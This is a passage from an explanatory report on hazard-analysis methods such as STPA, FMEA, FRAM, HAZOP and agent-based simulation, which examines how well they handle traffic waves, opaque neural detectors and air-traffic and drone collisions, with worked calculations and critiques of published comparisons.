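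Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident of this sort. A US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The software worked as its designers intended, but the pilot had the wrong model of what the command would do.

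Analysts also look for late or missing feedback. If the cruise controller's radar signal takes half a second to process and the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the speed recorded for that car in the process model will be 4 metres per second too high. People can also lack feedback they need. Leveson and Thomas mention a flight simulator in Graz whose rudder pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The better remedy was to change the software, but an analyst who studied only the pedals might have recommended stronger ones.

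STPA is also good at revealing tasks that no controller is assigned. In the earlier example of two cars 47 metres apart, the leading car braked hard for a fallen load and the car behind ran into it, although every part met its specification. An STPA team would reach this case through the entry "no hard braking when the car ahead brakes hard". They would then look for a controller in the following car that should command hard braking and find none, because the cruise controller brakes only gently and the detector responds only to stationary objects. The remedy might be a radio signal from the braking car or a detector that also responds to hard braking ahead. An FMEA would be unlikely to suggest either, because no part has failed.

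### Where the control structure falls short

The traffic wave is harder to capture. If the car maker draws the boundary round one car, the others are outside it. If the boundary includes forty cars, the diagram has forty identical control loops side by side, with no controller above them to keep a slowdown from growing. The cars send each other no commands, so when one slows down, the car behind only receives new radar readings.

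An analyst could look for hazards by asking where a controller is missing. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline chose its own times and routes, there would be chaos when they all tried to land at Chicago at 5 pm, so air traffic control coordinates them. On the motorway, an analyst could ask who prevents slowdowns from growing and discover that nobody does. But she would first have to suspect that they might grow, which is harder to foresee than a queue of aircraft at a popular hour. Few people would guess that a line of properly working cruise controllers amplifies a gentle slowdown.

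Unsafe commands are also hard to describe when their danger depends on their size. "The cruise controller slows the car by more than the car ahead slowed" is unsafe only when it leads to a hazard. Slowing by an extra 10% matters little if one car is behind but is severe if there are thirty. The analyst would need the earlier calculation, or a simulation, to know which situation to write down. The diagram would not help, because raising the controller's coefficient from 0.27 to 0.63 makes the line of cars stable without changing any box or arrow.

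Analysts can also leave an interaction out of the diagram. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars brought ferries in Washington state to a standstill. To prevent theft, the rental company had fitted a device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and nobody could get the cars off until tow trucks arrived. A diagram with a thief, a car and an owner would not have revealed the problem, so what an analysis finds depends heavily on where analysts draw the boundary.

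On the motorway, hard braking tips the camera towards the ground, which may affect the detector. An analyst could easily omit the arrow from the brakes to the camera in her control structure, because this effect is neither a command nor intended feedback. STPA gives her a systematic way to examine the arrows she has drawn, but much less help in finding missing ones. Song accepts that different people may draw different control structures for the same system and that no method can prove an analysis complete.

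### FRAM and ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel, who devised FRAM, took the idea from physics, where random noise can strengthen a signal otherwise too weak to detect. He argues that small variations in one activity may similarly go unnoticed until variations in the surrounding activities amplify them.

Song sets out the four steps of FRAM. Analysts first list the system's activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describe each by six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and controls. They then rate how much each function is likely to vary under conditions such as time pressure or poor training. The three ratings correspond roughly to adequate, inadequate and unpredictable. Next, they look for unintended connections by matching the outputs of some functions to the inputs and other aspects of others. Finally, they propose ways to damp the variation, from physical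 barriers to rules.

In a FRAM model of the motorway, "follow the car ahead" could be a function of every car. Its output, the car's speed, is an input to the same function in the car behind. The diagram then shows the chain through forty cars without requiring a failed part or a common controller. In this respect, FRAM models the wave better than STPA does.

The ratings, however, could lead analysts away from the problem. According to Hollnagel's general guidance, technical functions vary little and depend little on their surroundings, while human and organisational functions vary much more. A cruise controller always gives the same output for the same inputs, so analysts would probably rate it as stable. But the wave grows because of how each controller responds to variation from outside. A three-point rating also cannot distinguish a car that shrinks a slowdown by 10% from one that enlarges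 it by 10%. The guidance fits the detector poorly too, because the detector is a technical function whose output may depend heavily on light and weather.

Song considered FRAM for the nuclear shutdown system and rejected it for three reasons. The system had only one main function, shutting down the reactor, so there was little for other functions to interact with. The ratings seemed subjective, and there was no clear way to tell which connections would cause trouble. In a pharmacy, for example, several later tasks depend on fetching the right drug, so an analyst might suspect a problem there, but Song thought this conclusion would be close to random.

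The first reason does not apply to a motorway, where many cars perform the same function. The other two apply more generally, but Song did not test them by trying FRAM on the reactor. STPA has some of the same subjectivity, as Song concedes, but its four types of unsafe control action give analysts a more definite list to work through.

### Why would the detector miss a pedestrian?

The first three steps of STPA work almost as well for the detector as for the cruise controller. An analyst can see that a car must brake for a person in its path without examining the network's weights. The analysis also produces a precise requirement that, when the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the detector must command braking while the person is still at least 56 metres away, plus whatever distance the car covers before the brakes take hold. Testers can use this requirement to decide which misses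 matter, since failing to recognise someone 200 metres away is harmless if the detector recognises her at 100.

The difficulty comes with the loss scenarios. If the cruise controller speeds up when it should slow down, an engineer can check the following distance in its process model. She may find that the radar was tracking a car in the next lane, and can then work out when this would happen again.

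For the detector, the corresponding scenario is that the process model does not match the real situation. This only repeats the unsafe control action the analyst had already written down, which is that the network did not register the pedestrian. An engineer cannot identify which numbers in the network represent "person ahead", so she has no process model to inspect.

Analysts can still identify causes elsewhere in the loop, such as a dirty lens, a late image or a lost braking command. Working through the loop may produce more of these useful scenarios than an FMEA would. But they all concern causes outside the network, so they don't explain why it would miss a pedestrian in a clear, timely image.

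One way round this is to treat the development of the detector as a control loop too. The developers are the controller, their choice of training images is a command, and the test results are feedback. An analyst might find that the training images contain few people in wheelchairs and the test images contain none, so the developers would never learn of the gap. She would have found a plausible cause, but she would still need to test whether the detector misses people in wheelchairs.

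Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to the processes surrounding text-to-image models. With each method, they separately analysed the preparation of the training data, the model's integration with other models in a product, and its use by artists. They interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and the team did not regard the analyses as complete.

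In the study, both methods revealed technical, social and ethical problems, even without detailed information about the model. That is encouraging for teams that buy a model they cannot examine. But the problems came from the processes and interactions around the model, so the study does not show that either method can explain why a model produces a particular output.

The later study by Rismani and colleagues, which found that STPA needed adapting to opacity, covered the sepsis warning system, an image generator, and a program that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes. The researchers used these cases to develop PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for applying STPA to AI. They report that it helps analysts notice small problems that add up to a hazard, take account of social causes of harm, and trace each harm to people who can reduce it.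 It also supports continued monitoring after release.

These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the cases that the researchers used to develop the guideline. The depth of information also varied between cases. For the insulin program, the lead researcher met two specialists monthly for eight months, whereas the sepsis system analysis relied mainly on a published article and included only one preliminary meeting.

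### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the many comparisons they know of, STPA revealed every causal scenario that the older methods did, and many more, at much lower cost. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons themselves. In one, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, the analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. The results of other researchers' comparisons are less one-sided.

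Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students in three groups of seven. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. They had up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The experiment therefore produced nine lists, three for each method, with these average results:

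| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the longest lists of requirements, and the differences between all three methods were statistically significant. It also took significantly longer than the others, contrary to the handbook's claim about the effort it requires. The STPA groups listed 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time, so they listed more requirements per hour.

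The students also rated the methods, and their ratings did not differ significantly for ease of understanding or ease of use. The paper's abstract also reports no significant difference in applicability, meaning how far the students could apply a method to software, but the detailed results show a clear advantage for STPA over FMEA (p = 0.003). The other null results do not show that the methods are equally easy, because an experiment with only 21 students could miss a real difference.

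The 44% figure for requirements is probably STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, not the proportion of the necessary requirements that they found with it. The three shares in the first row add up to 100%. They would add up to more if several methods had produced the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. So either the researchers counted duplicates separately, or no two methods produced the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door.

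STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller in the second row. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also based their list of types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. But the students had little experience of any of the methods, so the result suggests that STPA gives beginners useful guidance.

Sulaman and colleagues studied a system much like the motorway's detector and brakes. It warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. A colleague who had not reviewed those results then applied FMEA and found 21. The analyses took about the same time, and about 70% of the hazards on each list were in the most serious categories. The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other, since neither analyst had found everything.

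Only the STPA analyst listed unnecessary braking, which follows naturally from considering commands that are unsafe when given. However, the STPA analyst missed a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, which accounts for two of the three entries with the highest risk score on the FMEA list. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed signals, but no way to rank the hazards. The STPA analyst found all the hazards in the interactions between components that the FMEA analyst found, and more.

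The study cannot show whether differences in the results came from the methods or from the analysts who used them. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years' experience in research. STPA may have helped a less experienced analyst match a more experienced one, or two analysts using the same method might have differed just as much.

Neither analyst dealt with opacity in much depth. Both treated object detection as a single box and listed causes such as a faulty camera, a software defect or a communication error. Neither listed a condition in which a working camera and working software would miss an obstacle.

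Song studied the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, where three computers monitor the reactor and shut it down if at least two of them signal a shutdown. Engineers had already analysed the system with FMEA and fault trees. Song applied STPA to one of the conditions that trigger a shutdown, excessive neutron power, and compared the result with the original FMEA. With STPA, Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes, and covered more of the interactions between the computers, the operator and the other equipment. But Song judged the additions "not significant", and other safety studies of the station had already dealt with them.

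The test was demanding because many specialists had already examined the system. However, it involved only one analyst and one shutdown condition, and outsiders cannot check the comparison because the original FMEA is confidential.

### What a count of hazards can show

A hazard count depends on how finely analysts divide the hazards. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the STPA list includes unnecessary braking three times, once for each of three signals that could cause it. Another analyst might have written one entry with three causes, shortening the list by two without losing information.

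Matching two hazard lists raises the same problem. Sulaman and colleagues report 30 distinct hazards, of which 13 were common to both methods, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. Their table, however, leaves 11 of the 22 STPA hazards without a match, rather than nine, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two on the FMEA list. There are therefore 11 common hazards when counted on the STPA list and 13 when counted on the FMEA list.

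Comparing lists can nevertheless give a rough idea of how much both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Here, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If he also found half of all the hazards there were, his own list, which comes to 19 when each pair of entries that matches one STPA hazard counts once, is half of the total:

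22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

The analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about eight would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The overlap also gives no information about kinds of hazard that neither method finds. For example, two teams that each studied one car could agree on every hazard and both miss the traffic wave.

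A longer list is therefore evidence that a method prompts analysts to write more down, but not that the extra entries are correct or important, or that anyone would change the design because of them. At Darlington, for example, the longer list did not change the conclusions of the original analysis.

A better test would be to give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see whether they identify the cause. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases like this only STPA revealed the cause, but they give no figures. For the motorway, we could give several teams the cruise controller's documents and see how many discover that a slowdown can grow from car to car.

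## What can simulation find that analysts do not foresee?

Agent-based simulation can reveal behaviour that analysts never thought to look for. Programmers write the rules for each agent separately, let the agents act on each other and record what happens. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a car, a pilot or an alarm system. For example, a team that had never wondered whether slowdowns grow in traffic could discover that they do by simulating a line of forty cars and slowing the first one.

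### From rules to simulated accidents

Stroeve and Everdij (2017), in *Agent-based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport*, divide the work into two phases. In the first, analysts meet people who operate the system, describe how each agent behaves and what can disturb it, and reason through what would follow. This "mental simulation" is sometimes enough. If the interactions are too complicated to reason through this way, the analysts turn the description into a mathematical model, choose values for quantities such as reaction times, and run it on a computer.

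Simulation helps most with combinations of faults. Suppose the car maker has added a radio signal that makes a car brake as hard as the car ahead, after a delay of half a second. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 47 metres apart, both brake at 8 metres per second squared. The following car covers 15 metres before its brakes take hold, so it stops 32 metres short of the car ahead. If the radio delay is 1.4 seconds, it still stops 5 metres short. If the delay is normal but the radar overstates the gap by 10 metres, the cars start only 37 metres apart and the following car stops 22 metres short. With both faults, it hits the car ahead at about 9 metres per second.

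An analyst could work this out by hand if she thought to pair those two faults. But 20 possible faults form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all.

### Learning from simulated crashes

Researchers at the University of York developed a way to search such combinations. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) uses machine learning to extract possible causes of accidents from simulations, with a military case study. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe the full method in a chapter of the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008).

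The analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and a list of deviations, which are ways an agent might depart from its normal behaviour. They draw up the list by applying five guide words to six aspects of an agent, much as a HAZOP team applies guide words to flows. They also estimate how likely each deviation is, and the program skips any combination of deviations whose probability is below a cut-off.

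Skipping combinations of deviations whose probability is below a cut-off can save a great deal of computing. Suppose each of 20 deviations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a run, and the cut-off is 1 in 10 million. The program runs any pair of deviations, which has a probability of 1 in a million, but skips any group of three or more, which has a probability of 1 in a billion or less. That leaves 211 combinations out of more than a million: one with no deviations, 20 with one and 190 with two. These probabilities assume that the deviations are independent. If several have a common cause, such as heavy rain that disturbs three radars at once, the program may skip a combination that is fairly likely.

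The run with no deviations is worth keeping because the York researchers expect some accidents to happen while every part behaves normally. A growing slowdown would appear in that run if the simulated line was long enough.

A learning program then receives the deviations and accidents from every run and builds a decision tree that links them. One of the chapter's examples is the rule that an aircraft collides with another if it loses radio contact. On the motorway, the rule might be that a late radio signal and a long radar reading together lead to a collision. Because the analysts choose the deviations, such a link is better evidence of a cause than the same link in accident records, where a third factor could explain both the deviation and the accident.

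Because the rule does not explain how the accident happened, the researchers also use a tool that works back through the log of a single run, from the accident to its immediate causes and then to their causes. If a drone bombs a target, for example, the tool might trace the bomb to an attack plan, the plan to a goal of destroying an enemy unit, and the goal to a report of the unit's position. An analyst can then check whether each step is plausible.

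Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that the method revealed "some interesting hazards" in two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry. They do not say how many of these hazards a conventional analysis would have missed, and they accept that the work needs repeating in a real development project.

### Two aircraft on one runway

Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues (2013) give more detailed results in *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation*. They simulated an aircraft that taxis across a runway while another is taking off. The taxiing crew does not realise that its route crosses the runway. Either pilot may see the other aircraft in time to brake. The air traffic controller may also notice the danger, or receive an automatic alert, and warn the pilots by radio. The model randomly varies when people look and how long they take to act, and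 the radar and radio sometimes fail.

The researchers switched four safeguards on and off: the taxiing pilot's lookout, the departing pilot's lookout, the controller's lookout and the alerts. They ran each of the 16 combinations a million times. The aircraft collided in about 1.7 of every 10,000 runs with all four safeguards working, and in almost 1 in 10 runs with none.

The paper's abstract concludes that alerting systems "do not really reduce the safety risk". The detailed results support this only for some combinations:

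| Who was not keeping a lookout | Increase in collision risk without alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody (all three were) | 1.1 times |
| Taxiing pilot | At most 1.5 times |
| Both pilots | 1.9 times |
| Both pilots and the controller | 4.2 times |
| Departing pilot | 6.5 times |
| Departing pilot and the controller | 46 times |

An analyst could have guessed that an alert might come too late if the controller has to pass it on by radio. In the simulation, the taxiing aircraft had often started to cross the runway by the time its pilot heard the warning. The departing pilot had more time to brake, so the alerts were valuable when he was not keeping a lookout himself. It would have been much harder to guess that the same alerts could make almost no difference in one case and cut the risk 46-fold in another.

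The smallest effect in the table may be due to chance. A risk of 1.7 in 10,000 means about 170 collisions in a million runs, and multiplying that by 1.1 adds about 17. If the runs were independent, random variation would typically produce a difference of about 19. The study therefore shows that the alerts had little or no effect when everybody was watching.

All these figures also depend on how well the model represents people. If real controllers pass on warnings faster than the simulated controllers do, the alerts are more useful than the table indicates.

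### How many hazards can a model include?

Air traffic researchers have also asked how many known hazards such a model could represent. In *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013) started from a database of more than 4,000 hazards, mostly from brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. They removed duplicates and local details, which left 525 hazards. They then randomly selected about half of these and looked for model constructs (reusable pieces of an agent model) that could represent each one.

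The researchers' laboratory already used 13 constructs, which covered 58% of the hazards well and 11% partly. Adding 11 from a university group brought these figures to 80% and 7%. The researchers then devised 14 more for the remaining hazards, and the figures became 92% and 6%. On this basis, they claim that the 38 constructs cover more than 97% of the hazards.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because the 97% measures how well the constructs fit the list of hazards that inspired them. The analysts wrote the last 14 of the 38 constructs specifically to fill the gaps, and ten of those fit only one hazard each, such as ice on an aircraft. They also judged the coverage by mental simulation, without running the 38 constructs together on a computer. The researchers kept the other half of the hazards for a later test, which would be fairer.

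Even a perfect score on that test would cover only hazards that somebody had already thought of. Simulation can still find new ways for known hazards to combine, but this study did not measure that.

A modelling construct that tracks each agent's beliefs about the others applied to 41% of the air traffic hazards, about twice as many as any other construct. Many of the known hazards thus seem to involve mismatches between the information held by different people and machines, which would be hard to represent in a model of one part at a time. Blom and colleagues compare the problem to Chinese whispers, in which each person unknowingly passes on a slightly wrong version of a message.

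Analysts can leave a hazard out of the simulation and estimate separately how much it would change the risk. This keeps the model simpler, but Blom and colleagues warn that it can hide emergent behaviour.

### Reaching rare accidents

Bouarfa and colleagues obtained enough collisions to study by starting every run with the taxiing crew's mistake. To get the overall risk, an analyst would multiply the collision rate in those runs by the chance of that mistake. If crews made the mistake once in 100,000 crossings, the overall risk would be 1.7 collisions per billion crossings.

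This is not enough if accidents remain rare after the initial mistake. Suppose two cars on the motorway collide in 1 run in 100 million. To estimate this rate with a typical error of 10%, an analyst needs about 100 collisions, which takes about 10 billion ordinary runs.

A technique called splitting needs far fewer, because it divides the path to the accident into stages. The cars might start 47 metres apart, with the first three stages ending when the gap falls below 30, 20 and 10 metres and the last when they touch. If 1 run in 100 reaches 30 metres, the program saves the state of every car at that moment in each of those runs. It then starts many new runs from the saved states, with fresh random variation, and counts how many reach 20 metres. If the proportion is 1 in 100 at every stage,

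P(collision) = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million.

The stages do not have to be independent, because each proportion is a conditional probability that the program measures from situations the previous stage produced.

With 40,000 runs per stage, about 400 reach the next stage. Under ideal conditions, each stage adds (1 − 0.01)/400, or about 0.0025, to the squared relative error. The four stages together add about 0.01, so about 160,000 short runs give the same typical error of 10% as 10 billion long ones.

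The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR (2021) concluded that it could effectively combine rare-event techniques with agent-based models of drone flights. Its demonstration estimated how often drones on several kinds of mission would come dangerously close to other aircraft. The model can also help engineers adjust a drone's collision-avoidance settings.

Splitting suits accidents that build up gradually, as a traffic wave does. It helps much less when a detector misses a parked lorry. The car gets closer to the lorry in every run, including those in which the detector is about to respond, so a short distance does not identify the dangerous runs. New runs from a saved state also need something to vary, because a fixed network will give the same outputs each time if the light, the road and the car's path stay the same.

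Analysts who only want to find dangerous situations can instead use evolutionary search, which typically keeps the worst cases so far, changes them slightly and tries again. *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense and Avoid Algorithms with Agent Based Simulation*, a thesis on drones, used this method to steer simulations towards increasingly difficult encounters. The thesis applied it to a prototype of ACAS XU, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and to a method for keeping several drones apart. The search picks situations because they are dangerous, so the number it finds does not show how often they would occur.

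### What the rules leave out

A simulation can produce only what its rules allow. For example, Gunter and colleagues' formula had no rule for a cruise control switching itself off, so their simulation of eight cars could not have predicted it, however many times they ran it. Likewise, if nobody writes a rule that hard braking tips the camera towards the ground, a simulated detector will never miss an obstacle for that reason.

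Small errors in the numbers can matter as much as missing rules. In the radio signal example, a delay of 1.4 seconds was harmless by itself, leaving 5 metres to spare, but that assumed both cars braked at 8 metres per second squared. If the following car brakes at only 7, perhaps because its tyres are worn, it needs another 8 metres to stop and hits the car ahead. An analyst who had not varied the braking would have wrongly dismissed the delay.

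Analysts therefore have to argue that a simulation is close enough to reality for their purpose. On the motorway, they can compare simulated cars with recordings of real ones. The simulated accident rate is harder to check directly because real accidents are rare, and a model that reproduces everyday driving may still be wrong about emergencies. Blom and colleagues separately estimate how much the calculated risk could change because of wrong values, missing hazards, a wrong model structure or a misunderstanding of how the operation is meant to work. This is good practice, but it covers only the differences between the simulation and reality that somebody has identified.

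Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly intended their method to find hazards, not to confirm that a system is safe. The model can therefore be imperfect, because finding one realistic, previously unknown hazard makes the exercise worthwhile even if others turn out to be unrealistic. A million runs without an accident are only weak evidence of safety, because the model may lack the rule that would have caused one. Alexander and colleagues also worry that a detailed animation can give engineers a false sense of security, and that a convincing explanation of one accident may stop them from looking for other causes.

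### Adding the detector

Analysts can simulate an opaque component, since a program can run a neural network that nobody understands. The York method allows for agents whose behaviour comes from a network. But when an analyst traces a simulated crash back to its causes, the trace stops at the detector's failure to report the lorry and does not explain why the detector failed.

One option is to run the car's actual network inside the simulation. The simulator has to generate camera images realistic enough for the network to respond as it would on the road. If the glare of simulated sunlight off a wet surface is unrealistic, the network may detect lorries that it would miss in reality, or the reverse. This approach also takes a lot of computing. With 40 cars and 20 images per second for each car, one minute of traffic requires 48,000 images, and a million such runs require 48 billion.

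AI agents that communicate in text are easier to test in simulation, because a program can supply text directly. The simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* could therefore use working agents, but the researchers invented the situations, which may differ from those the agents would meet in use.

The alternative for the motorway is an error model, which replaces the network with a simple rule about how often it is wrong. The simulation then runs much faster, but the rule must describe how errors cluster as well as how common they are. Suppose the detector misses a lorry in 1 image out of 1,000. If the simulation draws a new random number for each image, the chance of missing the lorry in all 20 images during one second is 1 in 10⁶⁰, so the simulated car will practically never hit it. But real successive images are very similar, and a network that misses the lorry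 in one will often miss it in the next. Cars behind with the same software will often miss it too.

A better error model would make misses last for several seconds, affect neighbouring cars at the same time and become more common in low sun, but its designer would have to know about each pattern first. If the detector also misses overturned lorries and no test included one, the model will leave out those misses, however many times the analysts run the simulation.

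## How can a learned component's part in a hazard be analysed?

To build an error model of the motorway's detector, analysts need to know when it goes wrong, which they cannot read from its weights. Some researchers classify the outputs that can cause harm. Others have extended HAZOP and STPA to a network's layers and training, or try to work out what its artificial neurons represent. Another approach is to assume the component will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage with something simpler.

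### When accurate output is dangerous

An FMEA starts with the ways a part can fail, but a learned component can contribute to a hazard without failing. Smith and colleagues therefore sort its dangerous outputs into four "hazard contribution modes", based on whether the output is expected and whether it is accurate. Engineers are meant to use these modes alongside FMEA. An output is expected if the component is performing as it did when its developers validated it. It is accurate if it is close enough to a reference, which is the true answer where one exists. For a component that learns by earning rewards, the reference is the action with the highest reward.

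| | Accurate | In error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car correctly measures its distance from a lane marking, but roadworks have made that marking obsolete. | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car crosses it. |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, although the rules of the air require it to bank right. | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. |

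In the lane-marking example, the developers left temporary and removed markings out of the training data. The component detects the old line and reports the distance to it correctly, so the car may steer into the next lane. The component would pass a test that compared the reported distance with the actual distance to that line.

The drone learned in simulation, where a program tried out actions and favoured those that earned the most reward. Banking left often avoids a collision, but when two aircraft suddenly meet head-on, each must bank to its own right so that they pass each other. If the drone banks left while the other aircraft banks right, both turn towards the same side and may collide. The drone took the best action according to its reward, which did not reflect this rule.

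Accurate output can also be dangerous when the developers' tolerance is too loose. Suppose the motorway's detector estimates the distance to a parked lorry and triggers braking when the estimate falls to 60 metres. At 30 metres per second the car needs just over 56 metres to stop, so an overestimate of 4 metres leaves too little room. Suppose the developers also count any estimate within 5 metres as accurate, and the specification allows errors of up to 8 metres.

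| Overestimate | Developers' verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | Accurate | The car stops just in time |
| 4.5 metres | Accurate | It hits the lorry at 3.5 metres per second |
| 7 metres | Inaccurate but within specification | It hits the lorry at 7 metres per second |
| 10 metres | Failure | It hits the lorry at 10 metres per second |

An analyst who looked only for departures from the specification would miss two of the three dangerous errors. Smith and colleagues recommend working out the component's safety limit from the needs of the whole system, then using it in the training data, the error measure and the tests. Here, the developers would use the stopping distance to derive a limit of less than 4 metres.

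Expected and unexpected outputs are harder to tell apart. The obsolete lane marking counts as expected even though the training data contained nothing like it. Smith and colleagues accept that the two differ little conceptually, and separate them mainly because the remedies differ. Developers can prevent many expected problems through better data and testing, but they depend more on detecting unexpected ones while the system is running.

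The classification also leaves out interactions between components, which Smith and colleagues put outside the scope of their paper. Yet their drone example depends on an interaction, since banking left is dangerous only because the other aircraft banks right. The four modes can prompt an analyst to ask whether a correct output could cause harm, but she has to study the component's surroundings to answer. Smith and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and they support it with examples rather than a trial on a working system.

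### Guide words for a camera

With HAZOP, the analyst can ask more specific questions about the outputs. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts its guide words to systems that interpret sensor data. "No" means the system misses an object, "as well as" means it reports one that is not there, and "other than" means it mislabels one. The paper adds "intermittent" for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again, or keeps relabelling, as the Uber car in Arizona did.

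Some of Molloy and McDermid's examples come from cars. A Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light. If such a car slowed down for the false light, a driver behind who didn't expect it to slow might run into it. Another Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a lorry crossing the road. They think this error was unlikely to be hazardous, because the false lorry would disappear as the car drove on.

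An error becomes hazardous when the system's internal picture of the world differs enough from reality to cause an unsafe decision. The software that makes the decision has no other picture to compare it with. The consequences of an error depend on the setting, so analysts have to consider the two together. For example, if a lane-centring system mistakes the ground beside the road for part of the road, the car may drive onto the hard shoulder of a motorway or onto a pavement in a city.

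This helps designers decide which errors to guard against, but it does little to explain them. In the worksheets for lane centring, the same few causes recur: a faulty camera, a value out of range, environmental conditions, a conflict with stored data such as a map, and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". The last covers the neural network's part, but it restates the error without explaining why the network made it.

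Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find such errors anyway. They reply that the errors are reaching cars in use, which is a good reason to search systematically. This is weaker evidence for their method, because they chose the guide words partly by studying known malfunctions. A fairer test would be whether the guide words help a team find unreported malfunctions.

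Their worksheets also contain a mistake, which shows that long tables need careful checking. The appendix on emergency braking swaps the effects of two errors. It says that the car brakes too early if it overestimates the distance to an obstacle and too late if it underestimates it. A car that overestimates the distance will in fact brake too late, and the paper's table for cruise control has this right. Because of the swap, the appendix lists the dangerous error, overestimation, as only an annoyance to the driver.

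### Extending the analysis to training and layers

The causes missing from such worksheets may lie in how developers built the network. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply HAZOP separately to the whole system, the development of the learned component and the inside of the network. They tried the method on an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. These entries are typical:

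| Level | Deviation | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The robot takes no action and drifts off course | No data from the camera | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | An image has the wrong label | A person made a mistake | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | A layer extracts the wrong features | Unsuitable pooling settings | Choose another type of pooling |

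Pooling shrinks an image by summarising neighbouring values, so it can discard detail that the network needs. Analysts examine networks of up to five layers one layer at a time. In larger networks, they group the layers into blocks by function.

The entries about development are the most useful in the motorway case. If annotators often mislabelled grey lorries, a team can find the mistakes by checking a sample of the images. The entries about the inside of the network are closer to general advice on designing networks. "Pooling may lose information", for example, applies to many detectors and does not indicate which lorries this one will miss.

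To explain an accident, analysts also have to connect the three levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" in the learned component might explain "no action" by the robot. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts choose the same words. They sketch a network of causes with a probability for each link, but their numbers are illustrative, and using such a network in practice remains an open problem. An analyst can therefore list a wrong label and a missed dock in the same study but have no way to show that one caused the other.

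Their paper named STPA as a next step, and three of its researchers took part in the study that followed, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023). It began with a literature search that found 144 papers, 31 of which applied STPA to systems with learned components. Qi, Dong and colleagues identified two gaps in these 31 studies. First, most covered only the system in operation, although the cause of an error may lie in the data or the training. According to the survey's table, only two also modelled development. Second, every study treated the learned component as a single unit.

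Their method, DeepSTPA, fills these gaps by adding control loops for each stage of development and for the layers of the network. They demonstrated it on an emergency braking system that learned by trial and error in simulation. For each action the car could take, the network estimates a "Q-value", the total reward the car can expect from taking it, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate.

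Suppose that in a certain scene the true value of braking is −1, because of the discomfort, and that of not braking is −100, because of the collision. If the network estimates the value of not braking as −0.5, the car will not brake. DeepSTPA lists this gap between estimated and actual values as an unsafe control action. Possible causes include too little variety in training and rewards too rare to learn from, and remedies include more varied training data.

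The analysis also covers mistakes by the developers, such as an incomplete reward. On the motorway, they might penalise hitting a lorry but forget to penalise braking hard for a shadow when another car is close behind. An analyst can find this omission by reading the reward, which people write. The study's examples from inside the network are less convincing. For instance, a layer may scan the image in steps that are too large and so miss detail. This is plausible, but the study did not show that it had made the network fail to brake.

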